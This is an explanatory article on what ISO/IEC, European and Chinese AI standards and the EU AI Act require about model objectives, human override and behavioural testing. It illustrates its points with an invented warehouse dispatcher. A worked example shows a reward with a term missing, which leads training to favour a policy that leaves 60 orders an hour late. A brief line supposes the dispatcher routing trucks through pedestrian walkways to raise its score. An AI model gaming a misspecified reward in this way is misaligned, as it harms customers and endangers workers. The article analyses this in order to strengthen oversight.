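# What industrial AI standards require about model objectives, human override and behavioural testing

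## What a standard can demand of an AI system

The ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021) define a technical standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, publish standards on subjects as varied as screw threads and emergency stop buttons, and since the late 2010s they have also covered artificial intelligence. A company that runs AI in a factory or warehouse now encounters three families of documents: international standards, chiefly ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management; European standards that support the EU's AI Act; and Chinese national standards, along with the policy papers that guide them. Machinery safety standards, most of them much older, also apply in these workplaces.

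A buyer who hears that a system "meets the standard" can't tell from that alone whether anyone has checked how it behaves. That depends on three points in the standard. The first is whether it sets any requirement on what the system is built to optimise. The second is whether a person must be able to override the system, either by replacing its decision with another or by stopping the machine. The third is whether someone must test what the system does across varied situations, including ones that reward shortcuts, or whether an accuracy score on a fixed dataset is enough.

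AI standards mostly regulate the organisation around the system, obliging companies to assess risks, assign roles and keep records. Firm duties to let a person stop a machine come mainly from machinery safety. Duties to test behaviour are weaker and leave much to the company's choice, and almost none of the documents cover the quantity that a model learns to maximise. These conclusions are provisional because several of the texts are still drafts and the conclusions depend on the wording of single clauses.

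### An invented warehouse

An invented example makes those clauses easier to read. In a warehouse, 60 driverless trucks carry pallets, and 40 human pickers take goods from the pallets to make up orders. A software dispatcher assigns every task, deciding which truck fetches which pallet, which picker goes to which station, and in what order. Its developers trained a model by rewarding good results, and the model learned its own way of assigning work instead of following hand-written rules. A software company supplies the dispatcher, and a vehicle manufacturer supplies the trucks, which have their own brakes, scanners and stop buttons. The warehouse operator runs both, and a shift supervisor follows the work on a screen.

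The objective here is the reward that the software company chose. Override takes two forms that are easy to confuse. The supervisor may want to cancel an assignment and give the job to somebody else, while a picker in an aisle may want a truck to stop at once. A working stop button lets the picker do that, but it does not correct the dispatcher, which may send another truck down the same aisle a minute later. Behavioural testing would check what the dispatcher does when an aisle is blocked, when half the pickers are new, or when it could improve its score by routing trucks through a walkway full of people.

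### Who writes the documents

SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology (JTC 1), writes the international AI standards. The European counterparts of ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC, set up their own joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 documents and had 48 in preparation, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 in preparation, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

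The two committees overlap by design. JTC 21 considers international standards for adoption, and agreements between the organisations let it adopt an ISO text in full. Where an international text does not fit European law, JTC 21 writes a new one. The European Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001. Its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so the Commission asked for a separate European standard.

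Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft the standards. Outsiders see little of this work and usually have to buy the finished text. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the matter in November 2026.

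The state is more directly involved in setting standards in China than in ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, which are associations outside government. The Standardization Administration of China, part of the government's market regulator, plans and approves national standards, and technical committees (TCs) draft them. TC 28 covers information technology and has a subcommittee for AI, while TC 260 covers cybersecurity.

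### Shall, should, may and can

Standards writers use a small set of verbs with fixed meanings, and the verb determines how binding a clause is. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that a user must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee considers particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission, and "can" states that something is possible or that somebody is able to do it. The rules give the example of electrical connectors, which "shall" conform to the electrical characteristics in a named standard, while their wiring "should" take the cable diameter into account. A manufacturer who ignores the advice on wiring can still claim conformity.

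In these documents, "must" refers to an outside constraint, such as a law of nature or a national statute, and does not itself create a requirement, though an ordinary reader may assume it does. In test procedures, an imperative ("Switch on the recorder") counts as a requirement. Chinese standards have their own drafting rules, GB/T 1.1, which use a similar scheme with *ying* for "shall", *yi* for "should", *ke* for "may" and *neng* for "can", so all three families of standards can be read the same way.

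Normative text defines a document's scope or contains its provisions, and a user who claims conformity must follow the requirements in it. Informative text explains or gives background. Normative text can also include guidance that a user is free not to follow. The contents list of ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), marks Annex B as normative, but the annex consists of implementation guidance. Clause 6.1.3, which is in the free sample of the 2023 edition, requires the organisation only to "consider" that guidance, so a company can read Annex B, decide against a piece of its advice and still conform.

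However, ignoring informative text can carry legal risk. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warned that after a damage claim a judge might hold that a company knew the informative text and had to follow it. They advised committees to decide clearly whether they need a requirement and, if they do not, to consider leaving the matter out.

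### Management systems, products and guidance

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its policies, roles, reviews and records. In the published sample, which runs from the contents list to part of clause 6.1.4, the subject of nearly every "shall" is the organisation or its top management. An outside body can audit an organisation against the standard and certify its management system. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, contains the requirements for these certification bodies. If the operator of the invented warehouse holds such a certificate, an auditor has found that its management of AI meets the standard. The certificate does not cover the dispatcher as a product or the brakes of a truck.

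Product standards describe a product's properties, such as its dimensions, its strength and how it stops. The manufacturer or a laboratory tests the product against the standard. Where a certification scheme exists, the certificate names a product, such as a model of truck, rather than a company.

Guidance documents such as ISO/IEC 23894 give advice, so nobody can certify conformity with them. ISO/IEC 42001 mentions ISO/IEC 23894 only in notes, as guidance on how to carry out risk management. Technical reports are more limited, because ISO/IEC rules bar them from including requirements, recommendations or permissions. CEN-CENELEC is preparing one, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, which explains how the European AI standards fit together. According to its abstract, the document is informative and has no legal effect. Vendors sometimes advertise that a product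 is "aligned with" a guidance document or technical report, but this phrase doesn't commit them to anything an auditor could check.

### When the law lends a standard force

ISO and IEC documents are voluntary. They become binding when a law or contract refers to them, a step the EU and China handle differently.

The European Commission can ask the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, which supports a particular EU law. A committee drafts the standard, the national standards bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission checks the text against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat them as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A provider may demonstrate compliance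 by other means, but must then justify its own method in full.

Meeting a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the legal provisions the standard covers. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to those provisions. According to Bisconti and Galisai (2026) in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a vague mapping weakens the presumption and increases the risk of litigation.

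For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and quality management. No area is devoted to the choice of a training objective, so any requirement on it would have to come under another heading, most plausibly risk management. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026.

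EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these standards to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other requested standards were still in development when the Parliament's researchers updated their briefing.

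Even for EN 18286, the extent of the presumption depends on the wording of the Act after its amendment in 2026. In its renewed request of 2025, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements on the AI system, from risk management to cybersecurity. The duty to run a quality management system, which EN 18286 addresses, is in Article 17. Whether or not the presumption extends to that article, a software company that follows EN 18286 for the warehouse dispatcher gains no presumption that people can oversee the dispatcher.

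The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows its legal force. GB alone, from *guobiao* ("national standard"), denotes a mandatory standard, and the Standardization Law prohibits making, selling or importing a product that fails one. GB/T denotes a recommended standard, which the state encourages companies to adopt. Even if a GB/T standard contains "shall" clauses, a company has a duty to meet them only if it claims to follow the standard or if a regulation or contract invokes it. GB/Z denotes a guiding technical document, typically for a field where the technology is still developing.

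### Four grades of demand

A document can leave any one of the three questions unaddressed, give advice on it, impose a process requirement or impose a system requirement. A process requirement obliges an organisation to do, decide or record something, while a system requirement obliges the system or machine itself to have a certain property. The clauses in the table are invented, and all concern stopping a truck.

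| Grade | What the document contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing on the matter, or a bare permission | No clause on stopping |
| Advises | A recommendation, a note or informative text | "The operator should consider a remote stop for all trucks." |
| Process requirement | A duty on an organisation | "The operator shall record who has authority to stop the trucks." |
| System requirement | A property of the system or machine | "The truck shall come to a standstill when a person presses the stop button." |

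The grade depends on what an assessor must examine to verify the clause, whatever its grammatical subject. "The operator shall ensure that every truck has a working stop button" is a system requirement because the assessor has to test the buttons on the trucks. If the assessor can verify a clause from the files alone, it is a process requirement, even if its subject is "the system". The grade is also independent of legal force. A process requirement in a harmonised standard can matter more in court than a system requirement in a standard that no law mentions.

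Process requirements also often let the organisation decide their content, which matters for all three questions. Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to establish criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable AI risks, but leaves the choice of criteria to the organisation. Two warehouses could set quite different limits for near misses between trucks and pickers, and both could satisfy the clause.

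AI standards rely heavily on process requirements, which is somewhat surprising because ISO/IEC drafting rules tell committees to specify performance wherever possible. A standard for tables, for example, should state what load and shaking a table must withstand, not require four wooden legs. Committees should usually leave out requirements on how a manufacturer makes a product and rely on tests of the finished product. The rules allow exceptions, such as pressure vessels, where an inspector may have to examine the manufacturing itself.

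This is partly because another rule allows committees to include only requirements that somebody can verify. The rule excludes phrases like "sufficiently strong" and any claim about reliability that no known test can confirm in a reasonably short time. It is hard to apply to learned systems. As Bisconti and Galisai point out, the same model can give different outputs for the same input, a small shift in the data can cause a large drop in performance, and benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching. They add that an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be intolerable in medical diagnosis, so a general AI standard cannot set thresholds that suit every use. They propose that general standards define methods, processes and forms of evidence, and that standards for particular sectors set the thresholds.

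This is a good argument about thresholds, and it also applies to the objective, since no established test shows that a reward captures what a warehouse operator wants. It is much weaker for override, because an assessor can check in an afternoon whether the supervisor's cancel command takes effect and whether a truck stops when someone presses a button. Neither check depends on an error rate that varies by sector. Bisconti and Galisai themselves list interfaces for overriding a system's outputs as something standards can require.

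## Which factory and warehouse systems are covered

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk, so whether European law obliges anyone to give the shift supervisor a cancel command depends first on classification. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, and that law provides for an outside body to assess the product. Under Article 6(2), its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as managing workers.

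The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explains how these rules work in industry and gives many examples. In July the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which changed the dates, the definition of a safety component and the treatment of machinery. The May draft is therefore still useful for its reasoning but out of date on machinery.

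### Safety components

A component meets the amended definition if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever its purpose. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, quality control and a few similar functions. However, Article 6(1b) still covers such a system if its failure would endanger health and safety.

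Many factory systems exist to save time or energy, so whether they count as safety components usually depends on what happens when they fail. The European Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is efficiency, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure leads to discomfort and wasted money. Malfunction includes wrong outputs, late responses and gradual drift, and the danger has to be more than a theoretical possibility. Because the definition depends on failure, it is hard to apply to a system that does exactly what its developers trained it to do, but for a badly chosen reward.

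The product must also fall into a category for which the relevant product law provides for third-party assessment, usually by a "notified body". Some product laws let manufacturers avoid the notified body if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Omnibus preserves that option, but the system still counts as high-risk if the manufacturer uses it.

### Machinery after the Digital Omnibus

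The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I. For products under the laws in Section B, the EU has to write matching requirements into the law of the sector concerned instead. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Under the amended Article 2(2), little of the Act applies to high-risk AI in machinery beyond the classification rule, an article on testing in real-world conditions and the Act's closing provisions. Such AI is still classified as high-risk, but its manufacturer no longer has to meet the Act's own requirements on risk management, oversight or accuracy.

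The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 26, which sets out the duties of companies that use high-risk systems, is not among the articles they must reflect. A company whose warehouse trucks use AI for emergency braking may therefore never have the Act's user duties for those trucks, and its duties as an employer will come from general workplace safety law.

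Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the change leaves workers in limbo for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The brake does not engage, and there is no record to show the driver what went wrong. They are right that AI-specific safeguards for such a vehicle do not exist yet, but "limbo" is too strong because general machinery safety law applies throughout. The new Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP. Products in Section A also will not have to meet the Act's AI requirements before August 2028.

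The content of the delegated acts is a bigger uncertainty than the delay. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards for a presumption of conformity. But as Ståhl and Romani point out, standards cannot create protections that the legislation does not guarantee, and there are few requirements for manufacturers to be presumed to meet until the Commission writes them. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The adopted wording does not exclude it, because the brake's purpose is to prevent injury and its failure would endanger people.

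The laws on lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain in Section A, so the Act can apply directly to AI that shuts down a pressure vessel but not to AI that stops a robot.

### Annex III: managing workers and running infrastructure

The Omnibus did not change the 2024 list of uses in Annex III. Point 4(b) covers AI intended to make decisions that affect the terms of work, promotion or dismissal. It also covers AI intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate how people perform and behave at work. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes worker management as a separate high-risk category under the Commission's draft. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the Commission reads the employment category broadly.

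Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A recital of the Act gives water pressure monitoring as an example. Most factories and warehouses only use these services, so they fall outside the category. A plant that also feeds a district heating network would have to check whether any of its AI protects that supply.

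Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they carry out a narrow procedural task or improve the result of work a person has already done. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include predicting a person's performance at work. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot avoid the classification just by adding a human approval step. A provider also cannot avoid it by splitting one system into modules that each seem harmless, because the Commission would classify the modules together if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual.

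### When the duties begin

The requirements start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. So in December 2026, no factory or warehouse has to meet the Act's oversight requirements for any system.

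Some systems will never have to comply, because Article 111(2) exempts those that reach the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, the exemption applies to a type and model, so it also covers units sold later. If the software company sells its first dispatcher in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without taking on high-risk duties, and its customers avoid them too. Article 111 contains no rule on retraining, which matters for a dispatcher whose developers update the model every month.

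### Six systems

The table gives the most likely classification of six common systems and the facts that would alter it.

| System | Likely classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality inspection | Not high-risk | It rates the workers who made the parts |
| Predictive maintenance | Not high-risk if a breakdown only halts production | It monitors parts whose failure can injure people |
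| Process set-point optimiser | Not high-risk if separate protection keeps the process safe | A bad setting could cause a fire, explosion or toxic release |
| Warehouse dispatcher | High-risk under Annex III if it uses pickers' behaviour or traits | It assigns work by location and availability alone |
| Camera that detects people near a robot | High-risk, with requirements to come through machinery law | The machinery rules do not provide for third-party assessment of it |
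| Language-model agent that issues production orders | Not high-risk | It chooses workers by their record, or controls dangerous equipment |

A camera that looks for scratches on castings does quality control, which Article 6(1a) excludes. A camera that looks for cracks in car brake discs is harder to classify, because a missed crack could kill somebody. For Article 6(1b) to apply, the system must also be a component of a regulated product, and this camera is part of the production line, not of the disc. The European Commission assesses danger "in the product context", which also suggests that the camera is not covered. The system is covered if its software traces faults to individual workers and ranks those workers, because that is evaluation of performance under Annex III.

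Predictive maintenance software estimates when a part will wear out. For a conveyor bearing, a wrong estimate means lost production. The draft guidelines treat wear detection as a safety function if failing to replace the part could cause physical harm. The brakes of a warehouse truck would meet that condition. The truck is machinery, so the AI requirements would come through the Machinery Regulation. The same software on a goods lift could fall directly under the Act.

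An optimiser that chooses temperatures and flow rates resembles the gas appliance in the Commission's example. Whether it is a safety component depends largely on the rest of the plant. If a relief valve and an independent shutdown system keep a vessel safe at any setting the optimiser can choose, a failure of the optimiser only wastes material and energy. Without those protections, a wrong setting could burst the vessel, and an optimiser sold as part of pressure equipment could then be a safety component under Section A. A manufacturer would need a failure mode analysis, not just the description in a sales brochure, to show which case applies.

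Annex III covers the dispatcher if it assigns tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Sending the nearest free picker to a station is probably not covered. The dispatcher is covered if it sends the fastest picker or keeps a picker who makes many errors away from fragile goods, and the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply because these assignments involve predicting performance at work. A supervisor's approval of each assignment does not change this. Leaving pick rates out of the data may not be enough to avoid coverage, because a learned model can infer who is fast from each picker's identity and completion times. The software company would then have to explain why that inference is not part of the system's intended purpose.

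Assigning pallets to trucks involves no worker, so it does not make the dispatcher high-risk under Annex III. The dispatcher is arguably a safety component because bad routing puts trucks among pedestrians, though the trucks' own scanners and brakes weaken that argument. If the dispatcher did count as a safety component of the trucks, which are machinery, the requirements would again have to come through machinery law.

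The camera near the robot is the clearest safety component of the six. The European Commission gives almost the same example, a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or slows the robot down. When the Commission published its draft in May, this classification would have made the camera subject to the Act's full requirements. Since July, there has been only a promise that similar requirements will appear in the Machinery Regulation.

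A language-model agent that reads sales orders, checks stock and issues production orders automates office work. A bad order may waste a week of output, but purely financial loss does not count as endangerment. However, the classification has to cover everything the agent is set up to do. The European Commission extends its rule on combined systems to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so an agent that also assigns orders to named workers based on their past performance would come under Annex III. The Omnibus mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the technologies a notified body is competent to assess.

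No binding oversight duty in the AI Act covers the inspection camera, the maintenance software, the optimiser or the agent in their ordinary form, or a dispatcher that ignores individual behaviour. Machinery law may still require a stop button on the equipment around them, but it does not entitle a planner to cancel the agent's orders or an engineer to reject the optimiser's settings. Those powers depend on the contract and on how the vendor built the software. The Act's AI literacy duty does apply to these systems, but the Omnibus softened it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level.

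### Who carries which duty

For a high-risk dispatcher, most duties fall on the software company as provider. It must build the system to meet Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight, run the quality management system that Article 17 requires, draw up technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment. Among Annex III systems, notified bodies currently assess only biometric ones, so the company assesses its own dispatcher, and no outside body has to test the cancel command before the first sale.

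The warehouse operator is the deployer. Under Article 26, it must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before introducing a high-risk system at work, an employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives. These are mainly process requirements, and they don't give a supervisor a way to override an assignment if the provider hasn't built a usable one.

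A plant that builds a high-risk system for itself takes on both roles, because the Act counts a company's own use as putting a system into service. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for EN 18286, includes part of the October 2025 draft, which gives an in-house system deployed internally as its example of putting into service. Plants with their own data science teams may overlook this because they don't sell the systems they build.

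A deployer can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If the operator buys a dispatcher that assigns work by distance and then configures it to use pick rates, Article 25 makes the operator the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor must normally cooperate by sharing documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and by giving access for testing, as the Omnibus now specifies. The vendor has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so an operator should check for such a clause before changing the settings.

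Upstream suppliers also have duties. If a high-risk agent runs on another company's language model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the agent's provider needs to comply. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, whatever the risk classification of its systems. A factory could include all six systems in a certified management system, although the Act might impose oversight duties for only one of them. Certification does not change a system's classification or give a presumption of conformity with the Act. A certified company can still reuse some of its work, because the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

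EN 18286 is the furthest along of the relevant European standards and is now cited in the Official Journal. Its approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN's catalogue lists 4 August as the publication date.

Article 40(1) grants a presumption of conformity only for the requirements on the system itself, and the Omnibus left it unchanged. But the Omnibus added a passage to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption for the "requirements or obligations" in Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. Section 3 contains the duty to run a quality management system, so the legislators seem to have assumed that a standard like EN 18286 can give a presumption for that duty, even though Article 40(1) does not provide for it.

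The draft standards prEN 18228, on risk management, and prEN 18229-3, on human oversight, matter more for the dispatcher's behaviour. Portail Qualité listed both as under development in July 2026, and neither was finished by October, so providers cannot yet use either to gain a presumption of conformity.

These drafts may also go through fewer steps than usual before publication. National standards bodies normally vote on a draft twice, first at a public enquiry and then in a formal vote after the committee has revised the text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of them. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft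 with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote. The committee would then address the enquiry comments in the next version, starting work on it immediately after publication.

CEN-CENELEC defends the measures as exceptional and temporary, and points out that working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, which remains open to all national members and stakeholders. However, comments made at the enquiry may come too late to affect the first edition. EN 18286 appears to have taken the longer route, since its catalogue entry records a formal approval and its scope now includes a sentence, absent from the enquiry draft, that aims it primarily at providers of high-risk systems. If prEN 18229-3 takes the shorter route, a national body that finds the override clause too vague may have to wait for the second edition to get it changed. Providers could rely on the first edition as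 soon as the Commission cited it, so the Commission's review before citation would be the last chance to stop a weak clause from giving a presumption of conformity.

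## Three meanings of "objective" in the standards

AI standards often use the word "objective", but usually for something other than what a model learns to maximise. In the invented warehouse, the word could refer to a goal that managers set for their use of AI, the job the software company sells the dispatcher to do, or the number the dispatcher was trained to maximise.

| Meaning | Who sets it | Warehouse example | Main provisions |
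|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation's objective | Managers | Raise picking productivity by 10% this year | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.2 and controls A.6.1.2 and A.9.3 |
| Intended purpose | The provider | Assign tasks to trucks and pickers | AI Act, Article 3(12); ISO/IEC 42001, control A.9.4; draft EN 18286, clause 8.3 |
| Training objective | The developers | The reward formula | AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(b) |

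### A reward with a term missing

Suppose the software company trained the dispatcher on this reward for each hour of operation:

reward = lines picked − 0.2 × truck-kilometres

A line is one product on a customer's order, so an order for shampoo and towels has two lines. The second term discourages needless driving. During training, the model tries many policies, or ways of assigning the work, and moves towards those that score well. Two of these policies compare as follows.

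| Per hour | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines picked | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Truck-kilometres | 500 | 450 |
| Late orders | 5 | 60 |
| Reward | 900 | 1,010 |
| Reward with a penalty of 8 per late order | 860 | 530 |

Policy A scores 1,000 − 0.2 × 500 = 900, and policy B scores 1,100 − 0.2 × 450 = 1,010, so training favours B. B picks more goods with less driving, but makes 60 orders late every hour, compared with 5 under A. It might do this by grouping picks that lie close together and leaving orders from distant aisles until their lorry has gone. B can score higher without any malfunction because the reward has no term for lateness.

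If the developers subtract 8 for each late order, A scores 900 − 40 = 860 and B scores 1,010 − 480 = 530. With a penalty of *p*, A scores 900 − 5*p* and B scores 1,010 − 60*p*, so A scores higher whenever *p* is above 2. B is therefore the better policy only if a late order does less harm than two unpicked lines. Any warehouse manager could easily have told the developers whether it does, but they never asked one.

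A clause could expose this omission by requiring someone to compare the reward with what the warehouse needs, or by leading someone to count late orders before B runs the warehouse.

### ISO/IEC 42001: objectives for the organisation

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 42001:2023 without changes. CEN approved the ISO/IEC text "without any modification" as a European standard in March 2026, so all three versions share the same clause numbers. European adoption does not make the text a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

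Definition 3.6 describes an objective as a "result to be achieved". According to its notes, an objective can apply to a whole organisation or to a single product, and a company may express it as a purpose, an operational criterion, an aim, a goal or a target. This wording is broad enough to blur all three meanings, and a reader could stretch "operational criterion" to include a reward. Under the last, more specific note, the organisation sets the AI objectives in an AI management system, in line with its AI policy.

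The requirements in clause 6.2 show that these are management goals. The organisation must establish AI objectives "at relevant functions and levels". They must be consistent with the AI policy, measurable if practicable, and take account of applicable requirements. The organisation must also monitor, communicate, document and update them. Its plan for achieving them must set out what it will do, what resources it needs, who is responsible, when the work will be complete and how it will evaluate the results. These requirements suit a plan to raise productivity this year, but not a reward formula, which has no completion date and which few companies would communicate to their staff.

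Complying with clause 6.2 would not reveal the missing term and could even hide it. Suppose the warehouse previously picked 1,000 lines an hour and adopted the 10% productivity goal as its AI objective. Policy B meets this measurable goal exactly, with 1,100 lines an hour. An auditor would find a documented objective, a responsible manager and a good result. The auditor would learn of the late orders only if the company had also set an objective for punctuality, and clause 6.2 leaves that choice to the company.

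Annex A lists controls, which are measures for dealing with risks. Its section A.6.2, on the life cycle of an AI system, can be confused with clause 6.2, which covers AI objectives. A company need not adopt every control, but it must justify each exclusion in a "statement of applicability". Several of the controls concern objectives or purpose.

Control A.6.1.2 requires the organisation to document objectives for responsible development, take them into account and build measures for achieving them into the development process. Under the guidance in Annex B, a company that has fairness as an objective, for example, should apply it to its requirements, data, model training and testing. This is the standard's most direct link between a management goal and the training of a model. If the software company had named punctual delivery as a development objective, following this guidance would probably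 have led it to include a lateness term in the reward. But companies don't usually think of punctuality as part of "responsible development", and the guidance is only advice.

Control A.6.2.2 requires companies to document the requirements for new systems and major enhancements. The guidance recommends recording the rationale for developing the system "and its goals". That could include the reward, but the guidance suggests more general content, such as whether a business case, a customer request or government policy prompted the project, and how the company can train the model. A company that recorded its goal as "faster picking at lower cost" would have followed this guidance.

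Control A.6.2.3 requires organisations to document the design. Its guidance lists typical design choices, including the learning algorithm, the type of model, the training approach and the way people interact with the system. The list does not include a loss or a reward. The guidance on control A.4.4 suggests documenting "optimization methods" as a tooling resource. An optimisation method is a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, and the same procedure works whether or not the reward includes late orders.

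Two controls concern the use of a system. A.9.3 requires the organisation to document objectives for responsible use, which again are the organisation's own. A.9.4 requires the organisation to ensure that people use the system according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation. It would matter if the warehouse operator started using the dispatcher's data to decide bonuses. It does not address the missing term, because the dispatcher assigns tasks under both policies, as its maker intended.

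The guidance on control A.6.2.6, which covers operation and monitoring, offers the best chance of finding the late orders. For each performance criterion, the organisation should identify "all relevant metrics as well as interdependences between metrics" and consider how existing processes without AI perform. A company that followed this advice would compare the dispatcher with the staff who used to assign the work, and would probably notice that lateness had risen with productivity. But the advice concerns systems in operation, so the comparison might come only after customers had started to complain. The guidance also concerns how a company measures performance, which can be quite different from what the model learned to maximise.

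*ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the ISO standard "light on detail". The lack of detail is partly inevitable in a text for every kind of organisation, but a general standard can still set firmer requirements for measurement. An Australian Government standard for AI requires agencies to "identify, assess, and select metrics appropriate to the AI system". It recommends, but does not require, that they re-evaluate the choice later and continuously verify that the metrics are correct. Even the required step concerns measures of success, and a team could choose excellent ones without comparing them with the reward.

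### The AI Act: a definition and a record

The AI Act uses "objective" in a sense much closer to the training objective. Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The reward in the example is an explicit objective because the developers wrote it down. If the software company had instead trained the dispatcher to copy the decisions of experienced staff, the explicit objective would be to match those decisions. Any habit of those staff, such as serving the largest customer first, could then become an implicit objective without anybody choosing it.

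Under Recital 12, the objectives of an AI system may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. This is the clearest distinction between the two in the European texts. In policy B, for example, the dispatcher's purpose is to assign warehouse work, but the objective it learned from is lines picked minus a penalty for driving. The recital only helps to interpret the definition of an AI system, and the definition only determines which software counts as one, so neither requires a provider to make the objective match the purpose.

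The Act attaches its duties mainly to the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, the technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements. If the software company advertises "on-time dispatch", it therefore makes punctuality part of the intended purpose, even if its developers trained the model on something else.

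Article 3(18) likewise defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. By that definition, policy B's higher reward does not prove that it performs better, and if the purpose includes on-time delivery, B performs worse. An inspector therefore has a sound reason to look beyond the provider's own score, provided the purpose is specific enough to judge the system against.

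Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain, comes closest to regulating the training objective. Point 2(b) requires the design specifications, including the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, "what the system is designed to optimise for", and the relevance of the different parameters. For the dispatcher, a proper entry would contain the formula and explain the weight of 0.2. Anyone who read it and knew that customers' orders have deadlines would see the gap.

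Point 2(b) is a process requirement, because an assessor can verify it from the file. The provider must describe the objective, but need not show that it fits the intended purpose. The provider must also record trade-offs, but only those that concern technical solutions for meeting the Act's requirements on high-risk systems. Trading punctuality for speed is a commercial decision and would not normally be among them.

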